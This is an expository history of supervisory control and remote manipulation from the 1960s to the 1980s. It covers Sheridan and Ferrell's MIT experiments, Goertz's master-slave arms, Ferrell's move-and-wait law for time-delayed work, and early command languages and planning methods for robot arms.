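# Supervisory control: how the human operator became a supervisor of machines, 1960s to 1980s

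## What supervisory control means, and what operators did before it

Supervisory control is a way of dividing work between a person and a computer. The computer runs the machine from moment to moment, while the person sets goals, watches, and occasionally adjusts the computer or takes over from it. Airline pilots work this way when the autopilot is flying, and so do the crews of many power stations and chemical plants. The idea grew out of experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, where the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied how people move objects with a remote mechanical arm.

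One of the MIT experiments compared manual control with supervisory control. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, described a program that drew a pair of mechanical fingers, a block and two holes on a computer screen. The subject had to pick up the block and set it down in the right hole. Under manual control, the subject used two knobs to set the fingers' sideways and vertical speeds and switches to open and close them, and had to attend to every part of the job. If the subject drove the fingers into the ground, toppled the block or let it land too hard, the run stopped with an error message.

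The subject could also flip a switch that started a routine for grasping and lifting. The knobs then had no effect while the program used signals from simulated touch sensors inside the fingers to pick up the block, after which it returned control to the subject. The subject only had to choose when to start the routine, watch it, and switch it off if it seemed to be going wrong. McCandlish thought that with a rich enough language of commands, a person could "cease being an 'operator' and become a 'supervisor'".

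### The supervisor's five functions

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop that the US National Research Council held in 1983, defines supervisory control as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". It gives a stricter and a looser version of the definition, depending on how independently the computer acts. A lift can serve as a simple example. Its doors close by themselves, but an attendant who sees a passenger hurrying towards them can press the "door open" button to reverse the action.

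Fuller cases involve five functions. A robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its own way round the furniture, makes a convenient household example.

- Planning is deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. The owner decides that the kitchen needs cleaning every day and the bedroom once a week.
- Instructing, which Sheridan also called teaching, is putting the plan into a form that the computer can carry out. The owner enters a timetable and marks the rooms on a map.
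- Monitoring is watching the automatic work to see whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments while it goes on. The owner glances at the machine's progress and turns up the suction for a thick rug.
- Intervening is breaking in to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency or to make a repair. The owner pulls the machine off a cable that has jammed its brush.
- Learning is drawing from experience whatever will improve the next plan. The owner picks up the cables before the next run.

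These functions recur at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat in a quick cycle, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning feeds back into planning more slowly still. Systems also differ in how much of each function they leave to the person. In the nuclear power plants of the early 1980s, electronics triggered the main safeguards, such as the high-pressure injection of coolant, in an extreme emergency. The crew took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy report a general belief at the time that people were far better than computers at getting the best performance from a plant in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the goals and equations for them.

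The number five is a convention. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), a report for the US Navy from the same year, lists six functions, adding the discovery that the automatic system has failed or has finished its task. Sheridan's later short statement, *Automation*, also lists six, but adds "diagnosing" between monitoring and intervening. This addition is sensible, since a person may notice at once that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

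The name comes from an analogy with the supervision of people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved. Sheridan and Hennessy use this analogy to advise on design. Because a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, a well-designed system would provide only the information that suits the decision at hand, present it clearly, call attention to failures, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results.

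The analogy overstated the abilities of the machines of the time. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, an early statement of the idea, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) hoped for commands at the level one would use with a very small child, such as "get this object" and "put it on top of that one". An experienced employee can usually guess what the boss would have wanted when the instructions run out, but nobody in 1967 could expect that of a mechanical arm.

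### The control loop

The supervisor hands the computer a control loop, the cycle of sensing a process, comparing it with a goal and acting on it. A driver keeping a car in its lane repeats this cycle continually, seeing where the car is, comparing that with the middle of the lane and turning the wheel a little. Engineers say that the person or machine completing the cycle "closes the loop". An action taken without checking its result is "open-loop", such as throwing a dart, which the thrower can't correct once it has left the hand.

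In manual control, a person continuously steers a machine and corrects errors as they appear, as a driver does when steering a car. Sheridan drew the simplest such system as two parts, a human operator and a controlled process. Displays carry information from the process to the operator, and controls carry the operator's actions back. With cruise control, the driver chooses a speed, and a device measures the actual speed and works the throttle. The driver supervises that control loop but still steers by hand, so one person can be a supervisor and a manual controller at the same time.

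Before the computer arrived, research on people and machines dealt mainly with manual control. Sheridan told this history in an essay from the 1980s, which a journal reissued as Sheridan (2020), *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*. He divides 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases, but warns that it is "always precarious" to put names and dates to ideas.

The first phase, from 1940 to 1955, began with the Second World War. Armed forces were putting huge numbers of people in charge of aircraft, guns and radios, and many of these machines did not fit their users. Some displays were too hard to read. Some cockpits were too cramped for large operators or had controls that small ones could not reach. Often the designers had not worked out what the operator would have to sense, decide and do. Government laboratories collected existing data and ran experiments to get the rest, with help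 from university psychologists, physiologists and doctors. The nickname for this work was "knobs and dials engineering". Its results went into handbooks for designers, and professional societies formed around it after the war.

One of its leaders, the American psychologist Paul Fitts, gave an early answer to the problem of function allocation, or deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, Fitts and his colleagues wrote that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, while machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks and calculating. Engineers came to call such comparisons MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction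 Research*, describe the approach as a one-time, static allocation, in which the designer permanently assigns each task to a person or a machine. Later researchers wanted the division to shift with the operator's load and the state of the task. Hancock and colleagues conclude that the field firmly favours assigning functions by rational methods, although Hancock, in his own part of the same article, calls that work "still controversial". The list also gave little guidance on supervision, where the person and the computer work on the same task and the person may take back any part of it.

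### The operator as an equation

In Sheridan's second phase, from 1955 to 1970, researchers described the operator with the mathematics that engineers already used for machines. The idea began earlier but spread in this period. Arnold Tustin published a model of this kind in Britain in 1944, and James, Nichols and Phillips followed in the United States in 1947, with tanks and aircraft in mind. By the end of the phase, the best models could predict a person's responses in such steering tasks with 95 per cent accuracy.

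Sheridan singles out a finding that Duane McRuer and his colleagues published in 1965. People adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that the person and the machine together behave in nearly the same way each time. A pilot who moves from a sluggish aircraft to a lively one handles the stick differently, and the combination hardly changes. It therefore makes more sense to model the pair than the pilot alone. A simple equation catches the pair's behaviour in the range that decides whether control is steady:

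dy/dt = ω × e(t − τ)

Here y is the machine's position and e is the error, the gap between the goal and that position. The lag between an error and the response to it is τ, and ω is how strongly the operator and machine together correct the error. The machine closes the gap at a rate proportional to the size of the gap τ seconds earlier. If ω multiplied by τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, the corrections arrive so late that they add to the error, and the machine swings wider and wider. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, ω can rise to nearly 8 per second before that happens.

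Researchers also borrowed Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication to count the bits of information that a person takes in and gives out, even when playing the piano, and the theory of radar detection to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise. All these theories worked for tasks that an experimenter could define exactly but, Sheridan wrote, much less well for using a word processor or diagnosing a patient. Computers brought many more tasks of that sort, including supervision, in his third phase, from 1970 to 1985. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as more intermittent than continuous, and more a matter of thinking than of eye and hand, whereas the field's best equations described the part of the job that computers were about to take over.

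### Goertz's arms

Manual control at a distance reached a high standard in the nuclear industry. Workers had to handle radioactive material inside "hot cells", sealed rooms with thick walls and protective windows. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built machines that let them do this from outside. Ferrell and Sheridan date the start of his work to the early 1940s, while a later review by Sheridan, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates it to about 1945. The first of the well-known arms dates from 1948.

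In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, Goertz reasoned that an object in space has six independent motions, three that move it from place to place and three that turn it. A general-purpose arm must be capable of all six and must also be able to grip the object, which makes seven. The operator of his device moved a "master" arm outside the cell, and a "slave" arm inside copied every motion. The joints resembled those of a human arm, except that the elbow telescoped instead of bending. When the slave met resistance, the master pushed back against the operator's hand, so the operator could feel the work as well as see it.

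Metal tapes and cables joined the first pairs of arms. Electrical and hydraulic links soon replaced them, and closed-circuit television replaced the window, so the operator could in principle sit any distance away. Gizmodo's *How the Atomic Age Gave Us Robot Surgeons* describes long hallways of hot cells at the Nevada Test Site with dozens of these arms. Engineers use the term teleoperator for a machine with sensors and arms that a person operates from a distance. Teleoperators kept people away from the radiation, but by an estimate from the 1970s, work in even the best-equipped hot cell took at least eight times as long as the same work by hand. The operator watched and corrected the arms' movements much as if the object were on the bench.

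### Why distance called for something new

Goertz tried to couple the operator to the remote hand as closely as possible, and Ferrell and Sheridan thought this the most promising approach over short distances. They thought it would fail if the operator was disabled or busy with other tasks, if noise or a shortage of power spoiled the signals, or if the remote site was so far away that every signal took a long time to arrive.

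The last of these mattered most in space. Sending a command to an arm on the Moon and getting back a picture of the result takes about 2.6 seconds. Adding 0.2 seconds for the operator's own lag, the equation above limits ω to about 0.56, roughly one-fourteenth of the earlier limit. An operator who kept correcting at the usual rate would lose control of the arm. For Mars the delay is at least 188 seconds, so twenty moves, each followed by a wait to see the result, would involve more than an hour of waiting.

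The Navy was fitting manipulators to submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms were replacing divers with machines as the work moved deeper. Undersea, delay was less of a problem than getting enough information back to the operator. McCandlish listed this difficulty among the most obvious drawbacks of remote work. Nuclear work had less need for a new method because Goertz's arms already served it. But Sheridan later noted in a review that supervisory control could help even without a delay, since a machine with its own sensors can react faster than a distant person when it is about to drop something or hit a wall.

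Sheridan came to these problems from manual control. He received his doctorate from MIT in 1959, with a thesis on how the behaviour of human operators varies over time, and joined its mechanical engineering faculty that year. MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, whose sponsors included the US Air Force, studied human decision making and motor skills. In 1967 Sheridan and Ferrell compared two ways of working when a tight link between operator and machine was impossible. Engineers could build a robot to do the whole job and handle every unexpected event by itself, or they could have a computer at the remote site make the routine decisions while a person set its goals and made up for its limited judgment.

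They chose the second, a machine that Sheridan would later call a telerobot. His reasons for using one in space were largely practical. Many tasks there were too unpredictable for a machine running a fixed program, and others would come up only once, so building a special device for each would be too heavy and expensive. An astronaut could do such jobs on the spot, but would be in danger and need an expensive supply of air, water and food.

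## Remote manipulation through a time delay, 1960 to 1966

In the early 1960s NASA was preparing to land machines on the Moon that people on Earth would have to operate. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so better equipment could not shorten the 2.6-second transmission delay between sending a command and seeing its effect. Black's MIT master's thesis, *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970), gives a longer round trip of five to six seconds when the signals go through a relay satellite.

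### Correcting a stale picture

Suppose a mechanical hand on the Moon is moving towards a rock at five centimetres a second. The operator sees it reach the rock 1.3 seconds late and takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the command to stop takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. By then the hand has gone 14 centimetres too far. If the operator pulls it back at the same speed and waits to see it reach the rock again, it overshoots by the same distance on the other side. At the limit of stability given in the previous section, the operator's corrections would keep the hand swinging forever, and each full swing would take four times the total lag, or about eleven seconds.

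The operator can avoid this by correcting more gently, but then the hand takes a long time to settle. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay*, a later analysis, distinguishes two effects of the delay: even a perfectly judged movement takes effect late, and an operator who steers by what the screen shows can follow only slow changes. The results of an experiment in which people tracked a target through a delay agreed with the analysis.

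Early research for NASA also used tracking. Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, describes experiments at Stanford University in which people followed a moving target while their control movements were delayed. The target's motion combined four waves of different frequencies, and at full speed the fastest completed a cycle in under four seconds. With the signal delay to the Moon and back, more than two-thirds of that cycle would pass before a person saw the result of a correction. Stanford researchers also studied steering a lunar vehicle from Earth with commands delayed by 2.6 seconds.

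An operator tracking a moving target cannot pause, but one doing manipulation often can, because an object such as a block on a table stays where it is. McCandlish noted that people had nevertheless supposed that delay would make remote manipulation impossible.

### The minimal manipulator

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested this with a much simpler machine than Goertz's arms. Their "minimal manipulator" had two directions of travel and a grip. The operator set the slave hand's position, rather than its speed, by moving a master control by hand. Subjects had to grasp a small block with the slave hand, which they could see clearly, although they could not see the master. The experimenters set the delay at 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Subjects took longer as the delay grew, but they could still do the task.

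Ferrell studied the problem in his 1964 MIT doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, supervised by Sheridan. Ferrell (1965), an article with the same title, described experiments on simple and complex tasks. Without instruction, most operators made one movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next. Ferrell called this the move-and-wait strategy.

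Moving and then waiting works because a picture of a stationary hand is still accurate when it arrives late. After each movement the operator holds still for one full delay, so the next decision is based on the hand's actual position. Each movement is open-loop, but the operator sees its result during the pause and can correct any error with the next movement. The delay still makes the task take longer, but it no longer makes the hand swing back and forth.

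The strategy depends on the remote scene staying still. If the hand is pouring a liquid and the operator tips the container back after seeing the right amount in the glass, the liquid keeps flowing throughout the delay.

### What each wait costs

Because the operators worked so regularly, Ferrell could predict how long a job would take. Black explains that the prediction needs three things: the delay, the time the task takes without delay, and the number of open-loop moves it requires. With a small allowance for the operator's reaction after each wait, the law is:

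T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

Here T is the time with delay, T₀ is the time without it, N is the number of waits, d is the delay and r is the reaction time. Sheridan and Ferrell had already suggested in 1963 that measurements made without a delay could, under certain circumstances, predict performance with one. In 1965 Ferrell modified the method and found that it predicted completion times accurately.

In a preliminary test from Black's trials, a subject moved a half-inch peg from one hole to another in 4.8 seconds with no delay. If the same job needed twelve waits, each with a 3.5-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time, it would take 4.8 + 12 × 3.7, or about 49 seconds. With the Moon's shortest delay of 2.6 seconds it would take about 38 seconds, and with a relay delay of 5.5 seconds about 73.

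In the 49-second case, the delay accounts for 42 seconds. Doubling the arm's speed would save only 2.4 seconds, while eliminating six waits would save 22. Engineers therefore have to reduce the number of waits to speed up the work, and the remedies that Sheridan and his colleagues later tried all do this in some way.

Ferrell also found that the number of waits rose in a straight line with a task's difficulty. He measured difficulty as the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the tolerance, the margin of error allowed at the end, so each halving of the tolerance added the same number of waits. Paul Fitts had proposed a similar measure for ordinary hand movements in 1954. Moving a peg 6.4 inches into a hole with half an inch to spare has a difficulty of about 3.7, using logarithms to base 2. Reducing the tolerance to an eighth of an inch halves it twice, which raises the difficulty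 by two, to about 5.7, and the increase would be the same for any distance.

### Testing the law on a full arm

The minimal manipulator moved in only two directions and could not turn or tilt an object, so Ferrell's law might have held only for such a simple machine. Black repeated the work with an Argonne E-2, an electrically driven descendant of Goertz's arms whose hand could move and turn in all six degrees of freedom.

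To create the delay, Black ran a single video tape through two recorders in succession. The first recorded the camera's picture of the task, and the second played it back. With 26.25 inches of tape between the heads, moving at 7.5 inches a second, the picture was 3.5 seconds old when the subject saw it. Sheridan and Ferrell had instead let their subjects watch the slave hand directly and delayed its response. For a stationary object the two arrangements are equivalent, since the operator waits just as long to see the effect of a movement. Black also hung black drapes round the subject and played white noise through earphones, so that the subject would not learn the result early from the sound of the motors or of a falling block.

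Three students who had never used a remote manipulator each practised for four and a half hours. They then stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate with a central hole over an upright peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and each student did every version ten times with delay and ten times without, making 360 trials in all. The students were paid two dollars a session regardless of its length, which gave them a reason to hurry and to avoid mistakes, since they had to repeat failed trials.

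All the subjects adopted the move-and-wait strategy, as did those in Black's preliminary tests. None had been taught it or knew of the earlier studies. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but the overshoot shrank with practice. They also found it natural to move the arm in several ways at once before stopping, which saved them a separate wait for each direction.

The 3.5-second delay made the tasks take about ten times as long, though that ratio applies only to this delay and these tasks. More generally, Black found that average completion time increased almost linearly with the average number of waits, both for whole tasks and for parts of them. Each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself.

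The straight line is less impressive than it looks, because each wait had to last about 3.5 seconds and waiting took up most of the time. The thesis shows that waiting determines completion time on a realistic arm too. But Black counted the waits from recordings of the delayed trials, so the thesis does not test Ferrell's more useful claim that an experimenter can predict the number of waits from trials without delay. Black admitted that the index of difficulty was hard to determine for complex tasks.

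Black's thesis split each task into getting hold of the object, transporting it and positioning it. Delay increased the share of time spent on positioning, the part that needs the most precision. In the plate task, reducing the spare room in the hole from half an inch to an eighth of an inch made little difference without a delay but a clear difference with one.

Part of the trouble was that a television picture gives a poor sense of depth. Without delay, the subjects had learned to make up for this by moving the object rapidly back and forth around its destination until it looked right. They could not do this with a picture 3.5 seconds old, and they often lowered the peg thinking it was over the hole when it was in front of or behind it.

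The students also had trouble holding still while they waited. Their arms drifted, and even breathing could move the master control enough to spoil a fine alignment. Black recommended a brake that the operator could apply with a fingertip, either to the whole arm or only to the motions that were already right.

Later work mostly supports the strategy. In a NASA simulation with delays of up to two seconds, operators gave up continuous control once the delay reached a quarter of a second. Their task times increased linearly with the delay, but their accuracy did not suffer. But when people did standard surgical training exercises with RAVEN, a robot from the University of Washington, they made more errors as the delay rose from zero to a quarter of a second and then to half a second.

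### Force that arrives late

Like Goertz's earlier arms, the E-2 normally pushed back on the operator's hand, but Black switched this off, so the students could not feel contact. Sometimes one of them pressed the slave's jaws so hard against the table that the arm could not move sideways, and had to wait out the delay several times before working out why.

Ferrell's *Delayed Force Feedback* (1966) showed that restoring the operator's sense of touch does not work if the force returns continuously to the hand operating the control. Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment supported this result. An operator who sees a delayed picture can wait for a new one before moving, but a delayed force moves the hand whatever the operator decides, and the system sends that movement to the remote arm as a new command.

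With the Moon's delay, the operator feels nothing for 1.3 seconds after the slave touches a wall, and goes on pushing. The force then reaches the hand, already large, and throws it backwards. The backward movement reaches the slave 1.3 seconds later and pulls it off the wall. After the same delay, the resistance disappears while the operator is still leaning against it, so the hand lurches forward and the slave hits the wall again. Continuous force feedback thus brings back the instability that waiting had removed.

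To avoid this problem, Black suggested showing the force on a screen, so that the operator could see it without being pushed. Sheridan thought the operator's hand might still briefly feel a sudden or unusually strong force, provided that the system weakened or cut off the hand's commands during that time. The operator would then put the master back where it had been.

The difficulty also affects work much closer than the Moon. A person on the ground can control a robot in Earth orbit through relay satellites, but with a delay of half a second to two seconds. Direct control with force feedback is infeasible under such delays, according to *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, an account of research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that also gives the delay range. Sixty years after Ferrell's paper, Van Opstal (2026), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology,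 still counts communication delay among the main challenges for long-distance force feedback, which has uses in surgery and disaster relief.

### Surveyor

NASA's first Surveyor craft landed on the Moon in June 1966. Surveyor 3, which landed in April 1967, carried a scoop on a motor-driven arm. Controllers in California used it to dig trenches, sending commands and checking the results in the lander's pictures. In January 1968, when one of Surveyor 7's instruments stuck before reaching the ground, controllers used that lander's scoop to push it down.

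With the Surveyor landers, people on Earth could do useful work on the Moon, including an unplanned repair. The work was slow, and Sheridan later wrote that Surveyor showed the problems of delay "vividly". He gave no timings, so the landers only illustrate Ferrell's findings.

### Drawing the arm ahead of its picture

Sheridan's laboratory later developed the predictor display, a remedy for the delay that left the person in direct control. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) explains that the operator's control signals go to the remote arm and, at the same moment, to a computer model of that arm. The computer draws the model as a line figure on top of the delayed video, in the position the real arm will reach when the signal gets there. The figure moves at once, and the arm in the video follows after a full round trip. If the operator stops for that long, the two coincide.

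An operator with this display can see where a movement will end and correct it before stopping, which reduces the number of waits in Ferrell's law. Noyes and Sheridan demonstrated the display for a manipulator arm in 1984. Sheridan reported that with delays of one to three seconds it reliably reduced completion times on various tasks by "50-150 percent". A completion time cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so these figures presumably measure how much longer the tasks took without the display. If so, the display cut completion times by between a third and three-fifths.

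The drawing's accuracy depends on the model used to generate it. It can show where the commands should take the arm, but if a block slips in the grip or rolls away, the operator sees the change only when the delayed video arrives. Sheridan acknowledged that researchers still had problems getting simulated arms to grasp simulated objects. Nobody had yet demonstrated the technique for an arm mounted on a vehicle that was itself moving under remote control.

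He also thought an operator could use the model to rehearse a manoeuvre, repeating it until satisfied, before sending any command from Earth to the real arm. But he thought prediction was relevant to the delay problem only when a person steers the arm directly, because a computer that closes the control loop at the remote site does not face that delay.

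## The operator becomes a supervisor, 1966 to 1973

A computer beside the remote arm should speed up work done under a time delay, because a routine that senses the result of each movement on site runs without the waits in Ferrell's law. McCandlish tested this in 1966 in a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised.

### McCandlish's experiment

The simulated fingers, block and holes ran on a PDP-1, a computer that MIT researchers shared. Redrawing the scene fifteen times a second used all its capacity, so McCandlish could work only at night and at weekends. The subjects were four engineering graduate students, including McCandlish, who were told to use as few commands as possible and to avoid errors. A command was any change in the setting of a knob or switch, and McCandlish used the number of commands as a measure of how much attention the task required. He also timed each run but told the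 subjects not to race.

The early trials had no automatic routines. Three subjects worked under eighteen combinations of delay, sluggishness of the block, and view, which was either a continuous picture or a 0.6-second glimpse every 4.3 seconds. Completion time rose with delay, as Ferrell had found, and the subjects eventually began to move and then wait. Two of them refused to believe that there was a delay when it was 0.27 seconds. The glimpses slowed the subjects down but hardly changed how many commands they gave. With a light block and no delay, the average time rose from 61 to 80 seconds, while commands rose from 19.1 to 19.8.

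McCandlish also tried still pictures instead of brief moving ones. Two subjects did about equally well with either. A third subject took 176 seconds with stills and 140 with moving pictures, but had done all the still runs first, so practice may explain the difference. McCandlish suggested that one narrow picture channel might serve several operators in turn.

The last experiment added the grasp-and-lift routine and two others. One lowered the block and searched for the hole, and the other set it down and let go. The search routine worked entirely by touch:

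1. It set the block's speed to zero and waited for any sideways drift to stop.
2. It lowered the block until a sensor showed that the ground was taking the weight, and recorded the height.
3. It lifted the block.
4. It moved the block a little to the right.
5. It lowered the block until it touched again, and compared the new height with the recorded one. If the block was no lower, the routine went back to step 3.
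6. If the block was lower, it was in the hole. The routine stopped and gave the knobs back to the subject.

The search moved only to the right, so the subject had to bring the block down to the left of the hole. McCandlish noticed that the subjects at first thought they only had to press switches. They still had to judge distances and speeds, though much less exactly.

For these trials the block was sluggish and the clearance in the hole was only 0.07 inches. Two subjects, K.C. and D.B., took part, with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds, about five times the round-trip signal delay to the Moon. The figures are averages over ten or more completed runs.

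| Delay | Routines used | D.B. commands | D.B. seconds | K.C. commands | K.C. seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20.0 | 90 | 22.0 | 91 |
| None | All three | 18.7 | 140 | 17.1 | 129 |
| 12.8 s | None | 32.2 | 260 | 24.2 | 230 |
| 12.8 s | Search and release only | 27.1 | 236 | 18.4 | 228 |
| 12.8 s | All three | 20.5 | 207 | 16.4 | 286 |
| 12.8 s | None, second series | 30.3 | 210 | – | – |

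McCandlish had asked both subjects to use fewer commands, and at the long delay the routines cut the number by about a third. But K.C. took longer with all three routines (286 seconds) than without any (230 seconds). With no delay, both subjects took about half as long again with the routines, which irritated them. A person who can see the hole can put the block straight in, whereas the routine had to stop, tap the ground and move along in hops.

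Ferrell's law gives a rough idea of what went wrong for K.C. Dividing the extra time the delay added by 12.8 seconds gives an estimate of the number of waits. For K.C. it was about 11 under manual control and 12 with the routines, so K.C. gave fewer commands with the routines but stopped about as often. McCandlish also observed that the operators still waited to see whether each step had worked.

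D.B.'s estimate falls from 13 waits to 5, consistent with the saving that the theory predicts. But practice may account for the whole improvement, because when D.B. went back to working without routines, the average time was 210 seconds, almost the same as with them. The subjects were also told not to hurry, so none of these times is strong evidence for or against supervisory control.

Both subjects said the routines made the delayed task much easier, and both looked less strained. D.B. objected to giving the routines up. McCandlish's only measure of effort was the command count, so these observations remain impressions.

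McCandlish also thought the error scores gave some evidence that people were more careless when they used the routines. Whitney (1968), in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, made the stronger claim that the operators relaxed and so made more errors than under delayed manual control. The counts don't support this. At the long delay, the two subjects failed 11 times while completing 21 runs with all three routines, and 10 times while completing 20 runs without any. D.B.'s second manual series produced 10 failures for 10 completed runs. McCandlish's own statistical test found no significant difference. It would take larger experiments to show whether reliable automation makes people complacent.

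Ferrell and Sheridan, writing in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (1967), also noted that subjects in the same trials at first did worse on the parts of the task that no routine covered. They were using the routines to make the job easier instead of to lower their score. When a routine had bugs, they kept calling up the picture to check that it was still working. Performance with automation therefore depends partly on how the operator chooses to use the effort it saves, and a designer who looks only at the final score may misjudge that performance.

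### Three loops

In the *Spectrum* article, Ferrell and Sheridan drew the supervised machine as three control loops. In the first, the remote computer senses and acts by itself to reach a short-range goal. In the second, the operator occasionally sets a new goal, adjusts the machine or guides it directly. The third runs entirely at the operator's site, where the operator tries commands on a local computer's model of the remote machine, and the model responds without delay.

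Ferrell and Sheridan reasoned that the best division of decisions between person and machine depends on the delay. If the person makes every decision, waiting slows the work. If the machine makes them all, it has to cope with anything that might happen, and nobody can say how long the work will take. The quickest arrangement is somewhere between these extremes, with the machine making more of the decisions as the delay grows. They presented this as a sketch, with no measurements to support it.

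When the delay is short, they wrote, an operator works fastest by direct control. McCandlish's runs with no delay are consistent with this. They argued for supervisory control at close range for other reasons, such as a poor view of the work or an operator who could not give it full attention. Their example was a device from the Case Institute of Technology in Ohio that let a paralysed person handle tableware, which they considered the first computer-run manipulator with a human supervisor. The device had no transmission delay, but its user could not have steered an ordinary master arm. Sheridan later gave another reason for supervisory control at close range, which was that the machine reacts more quickly than a person.

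The operator may also need no more than an "OK" while the machine is succeeding, but needs a detailed picture when something goes wrong. Ferrell and Sheridan thought designers would have to set aside some of the remote computer's limited capacity for finding faults.

### Telling the arm what to do

McCandlish's subjects could call three routines. A general-purpose machine would need far more, and the operator would need a way to ask for them. Heinrich Ernst had shown at MIT in 1961 that a computer with a touch-sensitive hand could stack blocks, put them in a box, and search for the box if someone moved it. But Ernst's system gave the operator no role once the program had started.

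People find it hard to describe movement in instructions because they rarely think about how they turn a wrist or close a hand. McCandlish quoted a related paradox, that the closer a computer's input language comes to ordinary speech, the harder its user must work to fit each request to what the formal system can handle. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed letting the operator combine symbols with gestures. For example, the operator might type "GET" and move an arm to show which object to get.

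Their students built some of this. In one project, the operator wore a small copy of the manipulator arm on the shoulder. Moving the copy closed switches, which signalled a PDP-8 computer to drive the real arm forwards or backwards. Other controls set the speed or the size of each step. Ferrell and Sheridan found this far more natural than typing the same commands, but slow and clumsy compared with a direct master-slave link.

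In 1967 David Barber, evidently the D.B. of McCandlish's experiment, wrote a command language called MANTRAN. Its basic instruction moved the hand in a given direction until a sensor changed state or the hand had gone a given distance. One program first moves the hand forward 10 units and left 500, then goes to different instructions depending on which touch ended the move. The operator could type this first line as "F 10 L 500" and let the computer fill in the words. The operator could also name a finished routine and use it as a single instruction in a larger one, building towards commands such as "put a on b".

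MANTRAN thus let the operator write plans that allowed for surprises, which matters most when a reply takes minutes. In 1968 Whitney noted that nobody had experimented extensively with MANTRAN, so it was unclear whether people could write such plans quickly and correctly during a real task.

### Searching for a plan

Whitney wanted the operator to state only the result, such as "Put the wrench on the shelf", and the computer to work out the movements. His method treats every arrangement of the hand and objects as a "state". Suppose a pair of jaws and a block can each occupy any of four positions along a line, and the jaws can be open or closed. That gives 4 × 4 × 2, or 32 states. An elementary command, such as "move left" or "open jaws", takes the system from one state to another, and each step is given a number for the time, fuel or risk it involves. A plan is a path from the present state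 to the desired one, and the best plan is the path with the lowest total.

The computer finds it with a procedure that the mathematician L. R. Ford had described in the 1950s. It gives the starting state a cost of zero and every other state a cost of infinity. Then it goes through the states repeatedly, applying the rule:

C(s) = the smallest value of C(n) + c(n, s)

Here C(s) is the lowest cost found so far of reaching state s, n is any neighbouring state, and c(n, s) is the cost of the step from n to s. If pushing a block into a hole costs 5 because the block may tip, the computer may first assign a cost of 5 to the state with the block in the hole. If gripping, carrying and releasing the block cost 1 each, the computer later finds that route and lowers the figure to 3. When a complete pass changes nothing, the computer traces the lowest-cost path backwards to get its list of commands.

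The number of states makes the search difficult. Ferrell and Sheridan described a case in which the jaws had to move block A to a new place while block B was in the way. With ten positions in each direction for the jaws and both blocks, there are two million combinations to search. If the operator instead tells the computer to move B aside and then move A, it has two separate searches of 20,000 states each, together a fiftieth of the original number. A person can usually see at a glance that B is in the way. This is probably the clearest argument in the early work for keeping a human supervisor, because it shows how much a good choice of subgoals reduces the search.

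Whitney got the method working with a simple arm that had touch sensors and moved over a ten-by-ten grid. The arm could grasp and place objects while avoiding others. In the full scheme, a large computer near the operator would make the plan and a small one beside the arm would carry it out, stopping at once if the touch sensors detected a collision. The method assumed a tidy site, objects that the jaws could easily grip, and a computer that had the location of every object, conditions that an unexplored stretch of the Moon would not have met.

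The work reached artificial intelligence researchers in 1969, at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1969) addressed the operator's side of the problem. Whitney (1969) presented the state-space method in a paper with the same title as the thesis, and compared finding the optimal path to proving as a theorem that the task is possible.

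### Unscrewing a nut

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California built a system that used both of the means of command that Ferrell and Sheridan had recommended. Hill and Bliss (1971), in *Tactile Perception Studies Related to Teleoperator Systems*, a report to NASA, described a mechanical arm with seven joints and a small computer that played the parts of both the home station and the remote one, with an adjustable delay between them. The operator could choose among three degrees of automation:

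- Under manual control, the operator moved the arm with knobs or with a jointed brace worn on the arm.
- Under automatic control, the operator typed two characters. One selected a test for the remote computer to make and the other an action to take if the test succeeded, such as "if the thumb sensor is closed, open the jaws". Six tests and seventeen actions gave 102 possible instructions.
- Under programmed control, the operator typed the name of a stored program, which could run through many such instructions without further help.

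The programs used a language called ARM, short for "algorithmic language for remote manipulation". Unlike Ernst's language or MANTRAN, ARM let the operator demonstrate positions as well as type commands. The operator steered the arm to the right place and typed an instruction to save its joint angles, so nobody had to describe the position in words or work out its coordinates.

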